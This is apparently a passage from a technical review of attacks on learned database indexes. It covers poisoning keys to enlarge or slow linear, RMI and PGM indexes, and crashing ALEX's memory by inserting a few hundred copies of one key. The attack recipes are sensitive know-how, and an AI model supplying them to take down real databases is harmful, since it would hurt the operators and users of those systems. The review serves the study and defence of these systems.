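Schuster and colleagues call attacks on machine learning a "universal" threat to learned components. The survey found many vulnerabilities across a broad set of components, which supports the word "universal" in the sense that almost any learned component deserves a security review. Three experiments are too few to show that almost any learned component is open to a practical, damaging attack, but the published attacks on other components that Sato and colleagues list provide some of the missing evidence.

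The claim has narrowed. In December 2022 the paper covered "learned systems" in general, and its abstract described them as being under active development. Schuster and colleagues published the final version in July 2025 under a new title, *Learned-Database Systems Security*, and its abstract described components that the database community was exploring. The word "universal" now applies only to databases. This fits the evidence better, since all three tested attacks were on database components. The claim has less direct support for memory managers, which are just as much a part of operating systems.

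### Automating the search

Newer tools automate part of the work by searching for inputs that make a system perform badly. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) presents LENS, which looks for inputs that widen the gap between a system's answer and the best possible one, without access to the system's code or model. Its tests covered traffic engineering (choosing routes for data through a network) and cluster scheduling (assigning jobs to machines). LENS found large gaps in learned systems, including some based on large language models, that scored well on ordinary benchmarks. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to the software that decides which servers run a cloud company's virtual machines.

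A tool like LENS could make the search for adversarial inputs much faster and less dependent on an expert's intuition. However, it measures how far a component falls short of a perfect solution, and classic components fall short too. To find the risk added by machine learning, an analyst would have to run LENS on both the learned and classic versions of a component and compare the results. This should be possible, since LENS also works on hand-written rules.

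The analyst would still have to check whether a real attacker could send the inputs the tool finds, and whether those inputs would hurt anyone else. A search for poor performance would also miss leaks like the one in the forecasting example, where the warning sign is an unusually fast query.

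## How much damage can poisoned keys do to a learned index before it is built?

Operators often build an index in one go from a complete set of keys. If an attacker supplied some of those keys, the model fits them along with the rest. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of this attack. Its motivating examples are datasets with many contributors, such as medical records volunteered by patients, or lists of signs of computer intrusions that any user can add to.

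Their attacker is white-box and knows every legitimate key. Before the operator builds the index, the attacker adds hostile keys, up to a fixed share of the number of legitimate ones. At a poisoning rate of 10%, there is one hostile key for every ten legitimate keys. The attacker may only use unoccupied values between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, because a key outside that range, like the 200 in the earlier example, would be an obvious outlier.

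Later studies mostly keep these rules. They find that hostile keys can multiply a model's error by hundreds and an index's size by more than a hundred, but that lookups slow down much less.

### Adding one key

A poisoned key can worsen a learned index's predictions for many other keys because it moves every larger key up by one position. In most regression problems, adding a data point leaves the existing points unchanged.

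The mean squared error of the best line has an exact formula. If *X* stands for the keys and *R* for their positions, the error is

*E* = Var(*R*) − Cov(*X*, *R*)² / Var(*X*)

The variance, Var, measures how spread out numbers are, and the covariance, Cov, measures how closely keys and positions rise together. If the keys are evenly spaced, the two terms are equal and the error is zero. The positions are always 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the first term depends only on the number of keys. An attacker with a fixed number of keys to add can therefore raise the error only by making the second term smaller.

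For the seven keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, Var(*R*) is 4, Cov(*X*, *R*) is 25.71 and Var(*X*) is 170.78, so the error is 4 − 3.872, or about 0.128. If the attacker adds the key 12, the three values become 5.25, 28.13 and 159.75, and the error rises to about 0.298.

| Key | Position before | Prediction before | Position after adding 12 | Prediction after adding 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 1.24 |
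| 11 | 2 | 2.39 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 13 | 3 | 2.69 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 19 | 4 | 3.59 | 5 | 4.24 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.55 | 6 | 6.52 |
| 36 | 6 | 6.15 | 7 | 7.23 |
| 39 | 7 | 6.60 | 8 | 7.76 |

Before the attack, only the search for 32 started in the wrong slot. Now the searches for 11, 13, 19 and 32 all do.

The attacker has to choose the key carefully. In the gap between 19 and 32, adding 20 gives an error of 0.154 and adding 31 gives 0.204, but adding 26 gives 0.073, a better fit than the original. A key in the middle of a wide gap makes the keys more evenly spaced, while a key at the edge makes a dense area denser.

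Kornaropoulos and colleagues saw this pattern in all their experiments and based their attack on it. The attack tries only the unoccupied values next to existing keys and picks the one that causes the largest error. That leaves 11 of the 31 candidates in the example, and it can rule out billions in a real database. The attack is also fast because it can update a few running averages for each new candidate instead of recalculating the error from scratch.

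Earlier researchers could not prove that the most damaging poisoned key always sits next to a legitimate one, but Sato and colleagues did in March 2026. They showed that as a poisoned key moves across a gap between legitimate keys, the error can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. It can't rise and then fall, so it is always highest at one end of the gap.

### Adding several keys

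To add several keys, Kornaropoulos and colleagues repeat the attack greedily, adding the most damaging key at each step and never revising earlier choices. In their tests, this always did as well as trying every combination.

Sato and colleagues found that the greedy attack can cause less error than the best possible attack, and the seven keys are one of their examples. The greedy attack adds 12 and then 10, which gives an error of about 0.560. The best pair, 37 and 38, gives about 0.602. The greedy attack misses this pair because 37 on its own causes an error of 0.2977, slightly less than the 0.2984 that 12 causes.

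They also proved that in the best attack, every hostile key is adjacent to a legitimate key or linked to one by an unbroken run of other hostile keys. This leaves few enough combinations to find the best attack exactly in small cases, such as 50 legitimate keys and up to five hostile ones.

For larger cases, they calculate an upper limit on the error that any attack can cause. They make the attacker's task easier by allowing the same key to be used more than once and by letting the attacker choose keys after seeing the slope of the line. Once the slope is known, the worst attack either puts all the poisoned keys on a single value or divides them between the smallest and largest keys, so a computer can check the possibilities quickly.

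In tests on sets of 1,000 keys, this limit was at most 1.25 times the error from the greedy attack, and 1.03 times on average. The greedy attack is therefore usually close to the best possible. The gap was wider in some tests with other numbers of keys, where the error from the greedy attack was as low as 64% of the limit.

Sato and colleagues also designed an attack that places poisoned keys in at most three runs, one at each end of the data and one in between. It produced errors up to about 1.16 times as large as the greedy attack's and was optimal in all 3,000 small cases they tested, but they constructed a few unusual key sets for which it isn't optimal.

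If an index can tolerate a tenfold rise in mean squared error, an operator can also use the limit to calculate a number of extra keys that the index can safely accept, even if an attacker chooses them.

### From prediction error to lookup time

On evenly distributed random keys, Kornaropoulos and colleagues raised the mean squared error of a single line by up to 100 times. Because the error is squared, this corresponds to predictions about ten times further from the right position. They found that the index would have to check up to ten times as many positions per lookup.

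The size of this increase depends partly on how well the line fitted the keys before the attack. When the keys followed a bell curve, which a straight line fits badly even without an attack, the error rose at most eightfold. The attack also raised the error less where legitimate keys already filled most of the available values, because the attacker had fewer places to put hostile keys.

Kornaropoulos and colleagues did not measure lookup time, because the optimised code from the original learned-index study was not public. How much a larger prediction error slows a lookup depends on how the index corrects it. If the index checks one slot at a time, an error ten times larger takes about ten times as long to correct. Exponential search doubles its step each time, so it needs only three or four more steps to reach ten times as far, and about three or four more to narrow the range.

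Sato and colleagues timed lookups with exponential search on a single line over 1,000 keys. A 20% poisoning rate made lookups up to 1.6 times slower. The same number of randomly chosen keys barely affected lookup time, so the slowdown came from the attacker's choice of keys. Squared error rose far more than lookup time, increasing tenfold at a poisoning rate of only 4%.

### Attacking the recursive model index

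A real index needs more than one line. Kraska and colleagues' recursive model index (RMI) arranges its models in stages. Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked a two-stage RMI with a neural network at the top and straight lines at the bottom, where each line covered the same number of keys. They assumed that the neural network always picks the right line, and poisoned only the lines.

The attacker now has to decide how many hostile keys to give each line as well as where to put them. Suppose the index holds a million keys, with 1,000 per line, and the attacker can add 10% more. An even split gives each line 100 hostile keys. An uneven split does more damage because some lines are more vulnerable than others, but a line with too many hostile keys might attract attention. Kornaropoulos and colleagues therefore capped the hostile keys in each line at two or three times the average, which is 200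 or 300 in this example.

The attack starts by splitting the hostile keys evenly among the lines and uses the greedy method to place them within each line. It then tests moving one hostile key between neighbouring lines, with a legitimate key moving the opposite way so that each line keeps the same number of keys. It makes the exchange that most increases the average error, and repeats this until further exchanges barely increase it.

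| Data | Largest increase in error, whole index | Largest increase in error, single line |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, evenly distributed | 150 times | 1,000 times |
| Synthetic, log-normal (bunched at low values with a long tail) | 300 times | 3,000 times |
| Salaries of 5,300 county employees in Miami | 24 times | 70 times |

The paper's abstract gives a 3,000-fold increase in error for the whole index as well, but its experiments support a 300-fold increase. On the real data, which also included the latitudes of about 303,000 schools, the error of the whole index rose by 4 to 24 times. Kornaropoulos and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the real and synthetic results to dataset size, since the synthetic sets were up to thousands of times larger than the salary data.

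These are all increases in squared error. In September 2026, Sato and colleagues ran the same attack on RMIs holding hundreds of millions of keys and timed the lookups, which became at most 1.04 times slower. One likely reason is that a few very bad predictions can dominate an average of squared errors while affecting only a few lookups. The attack may also have missed more damaging combinations of keys, because it assumes that every line covers the same number of keys and improves its first guess only by small exchanges. An attack designed for another index, the PGM-index, made RMI lookups up to 1.40 times slower.

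### Piecewise linear approximation and the PGM-index

The RMI in this attack gives each line a fixed number of keys, however large the resulting error. In piecewise linear approximation, the designer instead fixes the largest error allowed, called ε (epsilon). Each line covers keys until the next one would exceed that limit, and then a new line starts. Each line, together with its range of keys, is called a segment.

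The PGM-index uses a version of this procedure that produces the fewest possible segments. It then takes the first key of each segment, fits a second, much smaller set of segments to those keys, and repeats this until one segment is left at the top. A lookup starts at that segment. At each level, a line predicts which segment to use on the level below, and a short search within about ε positions corrects the prediction.

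The limit on error protects lookups from the attack described so far. If ε is 128, no stored key is more than 128 positions from its prediction, whatever keys an attacker adds. But an attacker can still add keys that force the index to use more segments to stay within the limit. This makes the index larger, because the segments on the bottom level take up most of its memory.

The seven keys show how. Suppose ε is 1. The line from the beginning of the report is never wrong by more than 0.55, so one segment covers all seven keys. Now the attacker adds 12 and 14:

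| Key | 2 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 | 32 | 36 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Key 11 is at position 2, so a line may predict at most 3 there. Key 14 is at position 5, so the line must predict at least 4. It therefore has to rise by at least one position for every three units of key. At that slope it would predict at least 10 for key 32, but 32 is at position 7 and the limit allows at most 8. The first segment has to stop at 19 and a second one covers 32, 36 and 39, so the two hostile keys have doubled the number of segments.

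### The attack on the PGM-index

Sato and colleagues turned this idea into an attack that works on hundreds of millions of keys. It goes through the keys from left to right, one segment at a time. For each segment, it considers ten numbers of hostile keys, from zero to 2ε + 1, and looks for the best place to insert them as a single run next to a legitimate key. More than 2ε + 1 would be unnecessary because, if the legitimate keys are far enough apart, that many hostile keys right after the first one make the line so steep that it misses the next legitimate key.

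The attack also has to spread its hostile keys over the whole index, so it weighs using each one now against the number of legitimate keys it would probably cut from later segments. It raises this estimate if it is using up its keys too quickly and lowers it if it is using them too slowly.

With ε at 128 and 10% hostile keys, the number of segments on the YCSB dataset rose from 663 to about 79,800, a factor of 120. On eight other datasets, it rose by a factor of 1.46 to 24.5. The same number of random keys about doubled the segments on YCSB and increased them by a factor of at most 1.30 on the others.

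YCSB is an extreme case. Its keys are user IDs generated for a database benchmark, and they are spread so evenly that a few hundred lines can describe 200 million of them. Sato and colleagues' three synthetic datasets had the next largest increases, of about 24 times. On Facebook user IDs, which are much less regular, the increase was 1.46 times. The increase is therefore largest for indexes that are very small because their data are regular.

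Sato and colleagues proved that each added key can create at most one extra segment, then calculated a tighter limit for each dataset on how many segments any attack could add. That limit was always less than twice what their own attack achieved. On the Facebook data, even a perfect attacker with 10% hostile keys could not raise the number of segments by more than 2.60 times.

Many real datasets contain repeated keys, such as timestamps that several records share. Sato and colleagues also tested a version of the attack on such datasets. On web logs, sensor data and Wikipedia timestamps, 10% hostile keys raised the number of segments by 2.67 to 4.93 times.

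### Why a larger error limit makes the index more sensitive

An operator who raises ε gets fewer segments and a smaller index, at the price of a slightly longer search. It also tends to make the index more sensitive to poisoning. Let *c* be the average number of legitimate keys in a segment before the attack. It takes about 2ε hostile keys to cut a segment down to almost nothing, so each hostile key removes about *c*/2ε legitimate keys. If there are *n* legitimate keys and λ hostile ones, the number of segments grows by a factor of roughly

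1 + (λ/*n*) × *c*/2ε

On YCSB with ε at 128, a segment covers about 302,000 keys. Dividing by 256 gives about 1,180 legitimate keys per hostile key. With 10% hostile keys, the formula predicts about a 119-fold increase, close to the 120-fold increase that Sato and colleagues measured. A segment covers only about 780 keys in the Facebook data, so the formula predicts a 1.3-fold increase, a little below the measured 1.46.

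The effect of ε depends on how quickly *c* grows with it. When the gaps between keys are random, the positions drift above and below any straight line, taking about four times as many steps to drift twice as far. Doubling ε can therefore make each segment cover four times as many keys, while the attacker needs only twice as many hostile keys to break it, so each hostile key does twice the damage.

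| ε | Increase in segments, YCSB | Increase in segments, Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.6 times | 1.45 times |
| 32 | 14.4 times | 1.45 times |
| 64 | 24.2 times | 1.45 times |
| 128 | 120 times | 1.46 times |

On the Facebook data, *c* grows only about as fast as ε, so the two effects cancel out and the increase stays the same.

Even so, lowering ε would be a poor defence for YCSB. With ε at 16, the index needs about 70,000 segments before any attack and 810,000 after it. With ε at 128, the attack causes a far larger proportional increase, but the poisoned index needs only 79,800 segments, about a tenth as many as with ε at 16.

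### How much harm is this in practice?

The index on YCSB grew 120 times larger but stayed small, going from about 0.01 megabytes before the attack to 1.2 megabytes afterwards. A B+-tree on the same poisoned keys took up 15.6 megabytes. The attacker had to add 20 million keys, which take up 160 megabytes at 8 bytes each, over a hundred times the memory the attack added to the index.

The table gives Sato and colleagues' measurements for six datasets, with ε set to 128 and 10% poisoned keys. The Amazon and OpenStreetMap datasets have 800 million legitimate keys each, and the others have 200 million each.

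| Dataset | PGM-index size, before and after (MB) | B+-tree size, after (MB) | PGM-index lookup, before and after (microseconds) | B+-tree lookup, after (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YCSB | 0.01 → 1.2 | 15.6 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Longitudes | 0.2 → 1.4 | 15.6 | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Longitude and latitude combined | 0.9 → 2.2 | 15.6 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Amazon | 4.2 → 10.5 | 62.3 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 0.95 |
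| Facebook | 4.0 → 5.9 | 15.6 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.80 |
| OpenStreetMap | 10.4 → 15.7 | 62.3 | 0.92 → 1.03 | 0.93 |

The PGM-index kept most of its memory advantage on every dataset. The B+-tree grew by about 10%, as expected with 10% more keys, and its lookup times hardly changed.

The attack did more harm to the PGM-index's speed advantage than to its memory advantage. Lookups took up to 1.22 times as long, probably because a larger index fits less well in the processor's fastest caches, and this erased most of the PGM-index's lead over the B+-tree. On the Amazon data, the PGM-index was about 17% faster before the attack and no faster afterwards. On the OpenStreetMap data, the two were equally fast before the attack, and the PGM-index was about 10% slower afterwards. An operator would no longer have reason to choose the PGM-index for speed, but it would still save a lot of memory.

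A user would not notice an extra 0.14 microseconds on one lookup, but a system that does millions of lookups per second and is already close to its limit would need more processors to do the same work. This damage is much less serious than taking the database offline.

The attacker also needs a lot of information. Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every legitimate key. Calculating the hostile keys took them between 1 and 14.7 hours on a computer with a laptop processor. Knowing ε helps, but the attacker can guess it. On the Amazon data, the number of segments rose by a factor of 2.50 when the attack assumed the correct value of 128, and by a factor of 1.36 when it assumed 32. On YCSB, even the worst guess they tried increased the number by a factor of 22.7. They did not test an attacker who has to guess the legitimate keys. Kornaropoulos and colleagues suggest that such an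 attacker could practise on similar data. This could plausibly teach the attacker the general shape of a dataset, but it is less clear that it would work here, because the attack depends on putting hostile keys right next to legitimate ones.

### Do the results carry over to other indexes?

The hostile keys that Sato and colleagues made for the PGM-index also enlarged other indexes built from line segments. FITing-Tree, an early design of this kind, grew by a factor of 1.25 to 18.5. PGM++, a newer version of the PGM-index, grew by a factor of 35,770 on YCSB. Although this is the most dramatic figure in the research on poisoned indexes, it is one of the least alarming because the index grew from about 50 bytes to only 1.7 megabytes.

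An earlier paper, *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures* (Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein, 2022), applied the attack on regression lines to several types of regression model, to the PGM-index and to ALEX, the learned index that accepts new keys. It compared average lookup times before and after poisoning synthetic data at rates from 1% to 20%. According to Jue, the models and indexes showed limited sensitivity to the attacks tested, but the datasets were relatively small, so larger or more realistic ones might give different results.

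The later experiments answer part of this objection. The finding on lookup time has held up fairly well, since lookups in the PGM-index took at most 1.22 times as long even with hundreds of millions of keys. Synthetic data also don't seem to explain why the attacks looked weak. Evenly spread synthetic keys are the easiest for a learned index to model, and in Sato and colleagues' tests the number of segments grew far more on them than on most of the real datasets. Growth in memory use is the main effect that a study of lookup times would miss.

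The same distinction helps to explain why hostile keys added before building barely slowed ALEX in Jue's tests, even though those of Sato and colleagues made a newly built ALEX index 98.6 times larger on YCSB. How finely ALEX divides its keys depends on how well its lines fit them, so keys that are hard to fit can make the index much larger without making each lookup much slower. Jue also used the older attack, which maximises squared error, and measured time on much smaller datasets, of up to 100,000 keys.

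An operator can't easily tell in advance how exposed a database is. The damage depends on how regular the keys are, and Zhang, Tang and Ailamaki point out in *How Hard Can Indexing Be?* that researchers still have no convincing way to measure how hard a dataset is for learned indexes. For the PGM-index, Sato and colleagues' upper limit partly fills this gap, because an operator can calculate it from the actual keys before choosing an index. The limit holds for any set of added keys, so it covers harmless growth as well as attacks.

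## How can inserted keys make a running index use up all memory?

Keys that an attacker plants before an operator builds an index make it larger or slower but don't stop it from working. A user who can insert keys into a running index can do much more harm, because the index reorganises itself as keys arrive. Researchers have crashed ALEX, a learned index that accepts new keys, with only a few hundred insertions.

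Ding, Minhas and colleagues (2020) introduced the index in *ALEX*. In their tests that mixed reads and insertions, it handled up to four times as many operations per second as a B+-tree and was never slower. The attacks exploit the features that make it fast.

### How ALEX stores keys

ALEX is a tree with a straight-line model in every node. The data nodes at the bottom hold the records, and the internal nodes above direct each search to the right data node.

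An internal node holds an array of pointers to the nodes below it. The node's line divides its key range into equal pieces, one for each pointer, so ALEX can calculate which pointer to follow. If an internal node covers keys from 0 to 20 and has four pointers, the first leads to keys from 0 to 5, the second to keys from 5 to 10, and so on. Several neighbouring pointers can lead to the same data node, which lets one data node cover a wide range where the keys are easy to model. The number of pointers is always a power of two.

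A data node keeps its keys in a gapped array, which is a sorted array with empty slots between the keys. When ALEX builds the array, it puts each key in the slot that the line predicts, or in the next gap to the right if another key is already there. Suppose the seven keys from the beginning of the report go into 12 slots, and the line predicts slot 0.3 × key + 1, rounded down:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
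|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 | | | 11 | 13 | 19 | | | | 32 | 36 | 39 |

The line predicts slot 4 for both 11 and 13, so 13 goes in slot 5. If a user inserts 20, ALEX calculates slot 7, which is empty, and puts the key there. If a user inserts 12, ALEX calculates slot 4, moves 11 one slot left into the nearest gap, and puts 12 in slot 4.

Most insertions are fast because ALEX only has to move the keys between the new key and the nearest gap. They become slow when many keys sit side by side with no gaps. In the worst case, ALEX has to move half of such a run to make room for one key.

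ALEX fills each array to at most 80% of its capacity to preserve the gaps. When another key would exceed that limit, ALEX usually copies the keys into a larger array that is 60% full.

### Wasting the spare slots

Empty slots use memory, so an attacker can try to make ALEX create as many of them as possible. This attack is the mildest of three that Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023) describe in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*.

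An array grows by a third when it goes from 80% full to 60% full. The attacker wants to push as many large arrays as possible over the limit with a fixed number of keys. Suppose the attacker can insert 100 keys into an index with three arrays:

| Array | Slots now | Keys needed to make it grow | Slots added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 150 | about 3,300 |
| B | 4,000 | 60 | about 1,300 |
| C | 2,000 | 40 | about 670 |

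An attacker who starts with the largest array inserts all 100 keys into A, which doesn't grow. The best plan is to insert them into B and C, which adds about 2,000 slots.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items to pack so that their total value is as high as possible within a weight limit. Here, the weight is the number of keys needed to make an array grow, and the value is the empty space this creates. An attacker may want an array to grow more than once, so Yang and colleagues give each array several options, such as leaving it alone or making it grow once, twice or four times. Option *j* for array *i* requires *k<sub>ij</sub>* keys and creates *f<sub>ij</sub>* bytes of empty space. The attacker chooses one option for each array to maximize the sum of *f<sub>ij</sub>* while keeping the sum of *k<sub>ij</sub>* within the available number of keys.

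Yang and colleagues tested this on indexes of 50 to 150 million keys. An attacker who knew the index's contents raised memory use by about 13% to 33%, compared with an index holding the same number of ordinary keys. When hostile keys made up 1% of the total, the increase was 13% to 15%.

The attack can't do much more because there are limits on how full an array can be. An array that is 80% full uses 1.25 slots per key, and one that is 60% full uses 1.67. An attacker can therefore increase the number of slots per key by at most about a third. If the arrays are 70% full on average before the attack, the increase is at most about 17%.

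Yang and colleagues also tested a gray-box attacker, who knows the general distribution of the keys. This attacker builds a substitute index from similar keys, plans the attack on it, and inserts the planned keys into the real index. The attack worked nearly as well on regular data such as YCSB, the evenly spread user IDs from the previous section. It did much less damage on map coordinates, because the substitute index resembled the real one less closely.

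Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the gaps with a fixed-size buffer that collects new keys and merges them into the main array in batches. The attacker could then no longer create large amounts of empty space, but ALEX would have to copy more data at each merge. This would require redesigning a central part of ALEX to save at most a third of its memory, and most operators would find it easier to leave some memory free.

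### How ALEX splits a crowded node

The attacks that use up all memory target the pointers in ALEX's internal nodes. To carry out these attacks, an attacker has to make ALEX split a data node.

ALEX estimates the cost of an average operation on a data node from the number of steps each search takes and the number of keys each insertion moves. If this cost is more than 50% above its estimate from when it created the node, the line no longer fits the keys well, so ALEX either fits a new line in a larger array or splits the node.

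Ding and colleagues added another rule for data whose distribution changes drastically. ALEX checks a data node after every 64 insertions and must split it if insertions into the node move an average of more than 100 keys per insertion. The rule is sensible for ordinary data because splitting a crowded node usually gives each half keys that are easier to model.

ALEX normally splits a node sideways, creating two data nodes that each cover half of the old node's key range. If all the keys lie in the left half of the range, they all go to the left node, which then holds as many keys as the old node did.

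The parent also needs a pointer to each new node. If it had several pointers to the old node, ALEX points half of them to each new node. If it had only one, ALEX doubles the whole pointer array by duplicating every pointer, then points one of the two pointers to the old node at each new node instead.

This doubling is needed because all the pointers in an internal node cover ranges of equal width. Suppose an internal node covers keys from 0 to 20, and one crowded data node needs a range only 0.01 wide. The internal node then needs at least 2,000 pointers, although nearly all of them lead to the same few uncrowded nodes.

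### How far the pointer array can grow

Doubling the array gives the crowded data node two pointers, and the split assigns one to each half. If all the node's keys go to the same half, that half is as crowded as the original node and has only one pointer, so its next split doubles the array again.

Each pointer takes up 8 bytes. Starting from four pointers, the array grows as follows:

| Doublings | Pointers | Size of the array |
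|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 bytes |
| 5 | 128 | 1 kilobyte |
| 10 | 4,096 | 32 kilobytes |
| 15 | 131,072 | 1 megabyte |
| 19 | 2,097,152 | 16 megabytes |

The doubling stops at 16 megabytes, the default node size limit in ALEX's source code (*alex.h*). Ding and colleagues chose the limit to keep individual insertions fast. A smaller limit would stop each array growing sooner, but it wouldn't cap total memory because the limit applies to each node separately.

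When the parent reaches the limit, ALEX can split the crowded data node downwards, turning it into an internal node with two data nodes below it. This new internal node starts with a small pointer array, which begins doubling in turn if one of its data nodes is still crowded. Filling 16 gigabytes takes 1,024 full arrays.

As long as the crowded keys stay together, each split doubles the size of one pointer array, so memory use grows exponentially with the number of splits until the array reaches its limit. It does not grow exponentially with the number of keys inserted, because a single insertion can cause many splits or none. It does not grow exponentially with time either, because each doubling copies the whole array and so takes about twice as long as the one before.

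### Crashing ALEX with adjacent keys

Schuster and colleagues were the first to turn this growth into an attack. The attacker inserts keys as close together as possible, so that ALEX has to halve the range many times before a split separates them.

The attack needs little knowledge of the database. The attacker looks at a sample of 1,000 keys to estimate their range, picks a random point in it, and inserts 10,000 adjacent keys just below that point. These keys are 1 apart if they are whole numbers and 10<sup>−13</sup> apart if they are fractional. The attacker repeats this at other points until the index crashes.

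Schuster and colleagues report that the attack crashed ALEX within seconds. An ordinary workload does not fill memory this way. At 70% full, ALEX needs about 2.3 gigabytes to store 100 million 16-byte records. Sideways splits are also rare in normal use. Ding and colleagues ran an equal mix of reads and insertions on indexes that began with 100 million keys. A full array led to a sideways split in only 79 of 26,455 cases on the longitudes dataset, and in no cases on the YCSB dataset.

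### Crashing ALEX with copies of one key

Adjacent keys eventually end up in different halves, but copies of the same key never do. Yang and colleagues use this in their second attack, in which the attacker picks any key in the index's range and inserts it repeatedly.

Many indexes must allow repeated keys. An index on customers' surnames, for example, needs an entry for every customer called Smith. None of the four datasets on which Ding and colleagues tested ALEX contained repeated keys, so their experiments could not have revealed this problem. They did describe ALEX as robust to "adversarial patterns such as sequential inserts", meaning keys that arrive in ascending order. Such keys are hard for an index to handle, but they are not concentrated in one small part of the range.

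Yang and colleagues illustrate the attack with an internal node that covers keys from 0 to 20 and has two pointers. The second leads to a data node for keys from 10 to 20, which holds 200 copies of key 13. These copies sit next to each other without gaps, so adding another means moving many of them. One more insertion pushes the cost over the threshold, and ALEX splits the node:

| Splits so far | Range of the node with all the copies | Pointers in the parent |
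|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 to 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 12.5 to 15 | 8 |
| 3 | 12.5 to 13.75 | 16 |
| 4 | 12.5 to 13.125 | 32 |
| 5 | 12.8125 to 13.125 | 64 |

After each split, ALEX inserts the 201 copies into the new node one by one. They form the same long run, so the cost is again too high and ALEX splits the node again. No split can separate equal keys, so this repeats until the machine runs out of memory, even if the attacker inserts nothing else.

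If each new copy moves half of the copies already there, a rough calculation puts the average above ALEX's threshold of 100 moves per insertion after about 400 copies. In the experiments, the attack needed between 423 and 692 copies. It crashed ALEX on all four datasets and on machines with 64, 128, 256 and 384 gigabytes of memory. The number of copies did not rise consistently with the machine's memory, because the last insertion starts a process that would fill any amount of memory. On the machine with 256 gigabytes, memory use rose by 0.84 gigabytes per second once the splits began, which would fill the memory in about five minutes.

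A B+-tree handles the same insertions easily, because it splits a full leaf into two equal groups of entries, whatever their values. At 16 bytes per record, 700 copies take about 11 kilobytes, or perhaps twice that if the leaves are half empty. Almost all of the damage therefore comes from using a learned index.

This attack should worry operators more than any other on ALEX, because the attacker needs only permission to insert repeated keys within the index's range and can hide the insertions among normal traffic. The attack takes a few hundred insertions, which is too few for most rate limits to stop.

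### Why the first attack works on some datasets and not others

Yang and colleagues also repeated the attack with adjacent keys. They loaded 10 million ordinary keys into ALEX, used the same settings as Schuster and colleagues, and stopped after inserting 200 million hostile keys if the index hadn't crashed.

| Dataset | Copies of one key needed for a crash | Result with adjacent keys |
|---|---|---|
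| Longitudes | 423 to 479 | Crash after 63 million keys with 64 GB of memory and 116 million with 128 GB; no crash with 256 or 384 GB, where memory use levelled off at 244 GB |
| Longitude and latitude combined | 428 to 441 | Crash after 2,069 keys |
| YCSB | 653 to 692 | Crash after 1,024 keys |
| Log-normal | 526 to 589 | No crash; memory use of about 5 GB after 200 million keys |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the first attack works on only two of the four datasets, but in their measurements it also crashed the two smaller machines on a third, longitudes. In that case, 63 million keys used up 64 gigabytes, while the same number of ordinary 16-byte records would take about 1.4 gigabytes. The attack failed completely on the log-normal data, where its 200 million keys used about as much memory as 200 million ordinary records would.

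On the combined coordinates and YCSB, the attack needed only about 1,000 to 2,000 keys to cause a crash. Both crashes came during the first batch of 10,000 keys, so in these cases the older attack was almost as efficient as the newer one.

Yang and colleagues attribute the attack's failures to where the keys land. In their analysis, the attack works only if a batch of keys falls into the leftmost data node of a part of the tree, and the attacker has to guess where that node is. A batch can also spread over two data nodes, or a split can divide it, which reduces the crowding.

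Rounding may be another reason. ALEX's models calculate in a standard 64-bit format that keeps about 16 significant digits, but YCSB keys are whole numbers of up to about 19 digits. In the upper part of that range, the format can represent only every 1,024th whole number, so a run of 1,024 adjacent keys is rounded to one or two values. The combined coordinates reach tens of thousands, where the gap between neighbouring numbers in this format is up to 36 times the attack's step of 10<sup>−13</sup>, so many of the supposedly different keys would be identical.

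Plain longitudes never exceed 180, and the log-normal keys are small enough for the format to represent every whole number exactly, so adjacent keys remain distinct on these two datasets. This explanation is a conjecture, but it matches the results on all four datasets. If it is correct, the quick crashes with adjacent keys are largely another form of the attack with copies.

### Repairing the way ALEX splits

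The simplest defense against the attack that inserts copies of a key is to forbid repeated keys, but Yang and colleagues object that this would make ALEX much less useful as a general database index. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who uses adjacent keys, especially if rounding gives different keys the same value in the model.

ALEX could instead divide a node's keys into two equal groups, as a B+-tree does. Copies of one key would then spread over several nodes, and each node would be less crowded. But the ranges would no longer have equal widths, so ALEX could no longer use a straight line to calculate which pointer to follow. Its internal nodes would need more complex models or have to search as a B+-tree does, and ALEX would lose some of the speed that people use it for.

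Yang and colleagues also consider a smaller change. When a data node becomes too slow, ALEX could move its keys to a larger array and fit a new line to them instead of splitting the node. The parent would need no additional pointers, and the attack with copies would fail.

This change would bring ALEX closer to a version for which Ding and colleagues proved a limit on the depth of the tree. In that version, ALEX splits a data node only when it reaches the maximum size, so a few hundred copies of one key would stay in a single array. The real ALEX also splits nodes because of their cost, and Ding and colleagues say that the proof does not provide a worst-case guarantee in practice. Even the version in the proof would limit only the depth of the tree, so lookups and insertions in a crowded node could still be slow.

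### How the repair opens a retraining attack

Yang and colleagues' third attack exploits this slowness. The attacker inserts runs of adjacent keys into a large data node of the patched ALEX. These runs make insertions slow, so ALEX copies the whole node into a larger array and fits a new line. But no straight line fits both the dense runs and the widely spaced keys around them. Insertions soon become slow again, and ALEX has to copy and refit the node again.

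ALEX checks the data node after every 64 insertions. If the node holds 640,000 keys and ALEX retrains it at every check, ALEX moves an average of 10,000 keys per insertion, compared with only a few for an ordinary insertion.

The white-box attacker finds the largest data node, locates the longest run of full slots in it, and inserts keys in the middle of that run. The gray-box attacker does the same on a substitute index and sends the resulting keys to the real one. The black-box attacker inserts runs of keys at random points in the key range. Yang and colleagues used runs of 200 or 600 keys.

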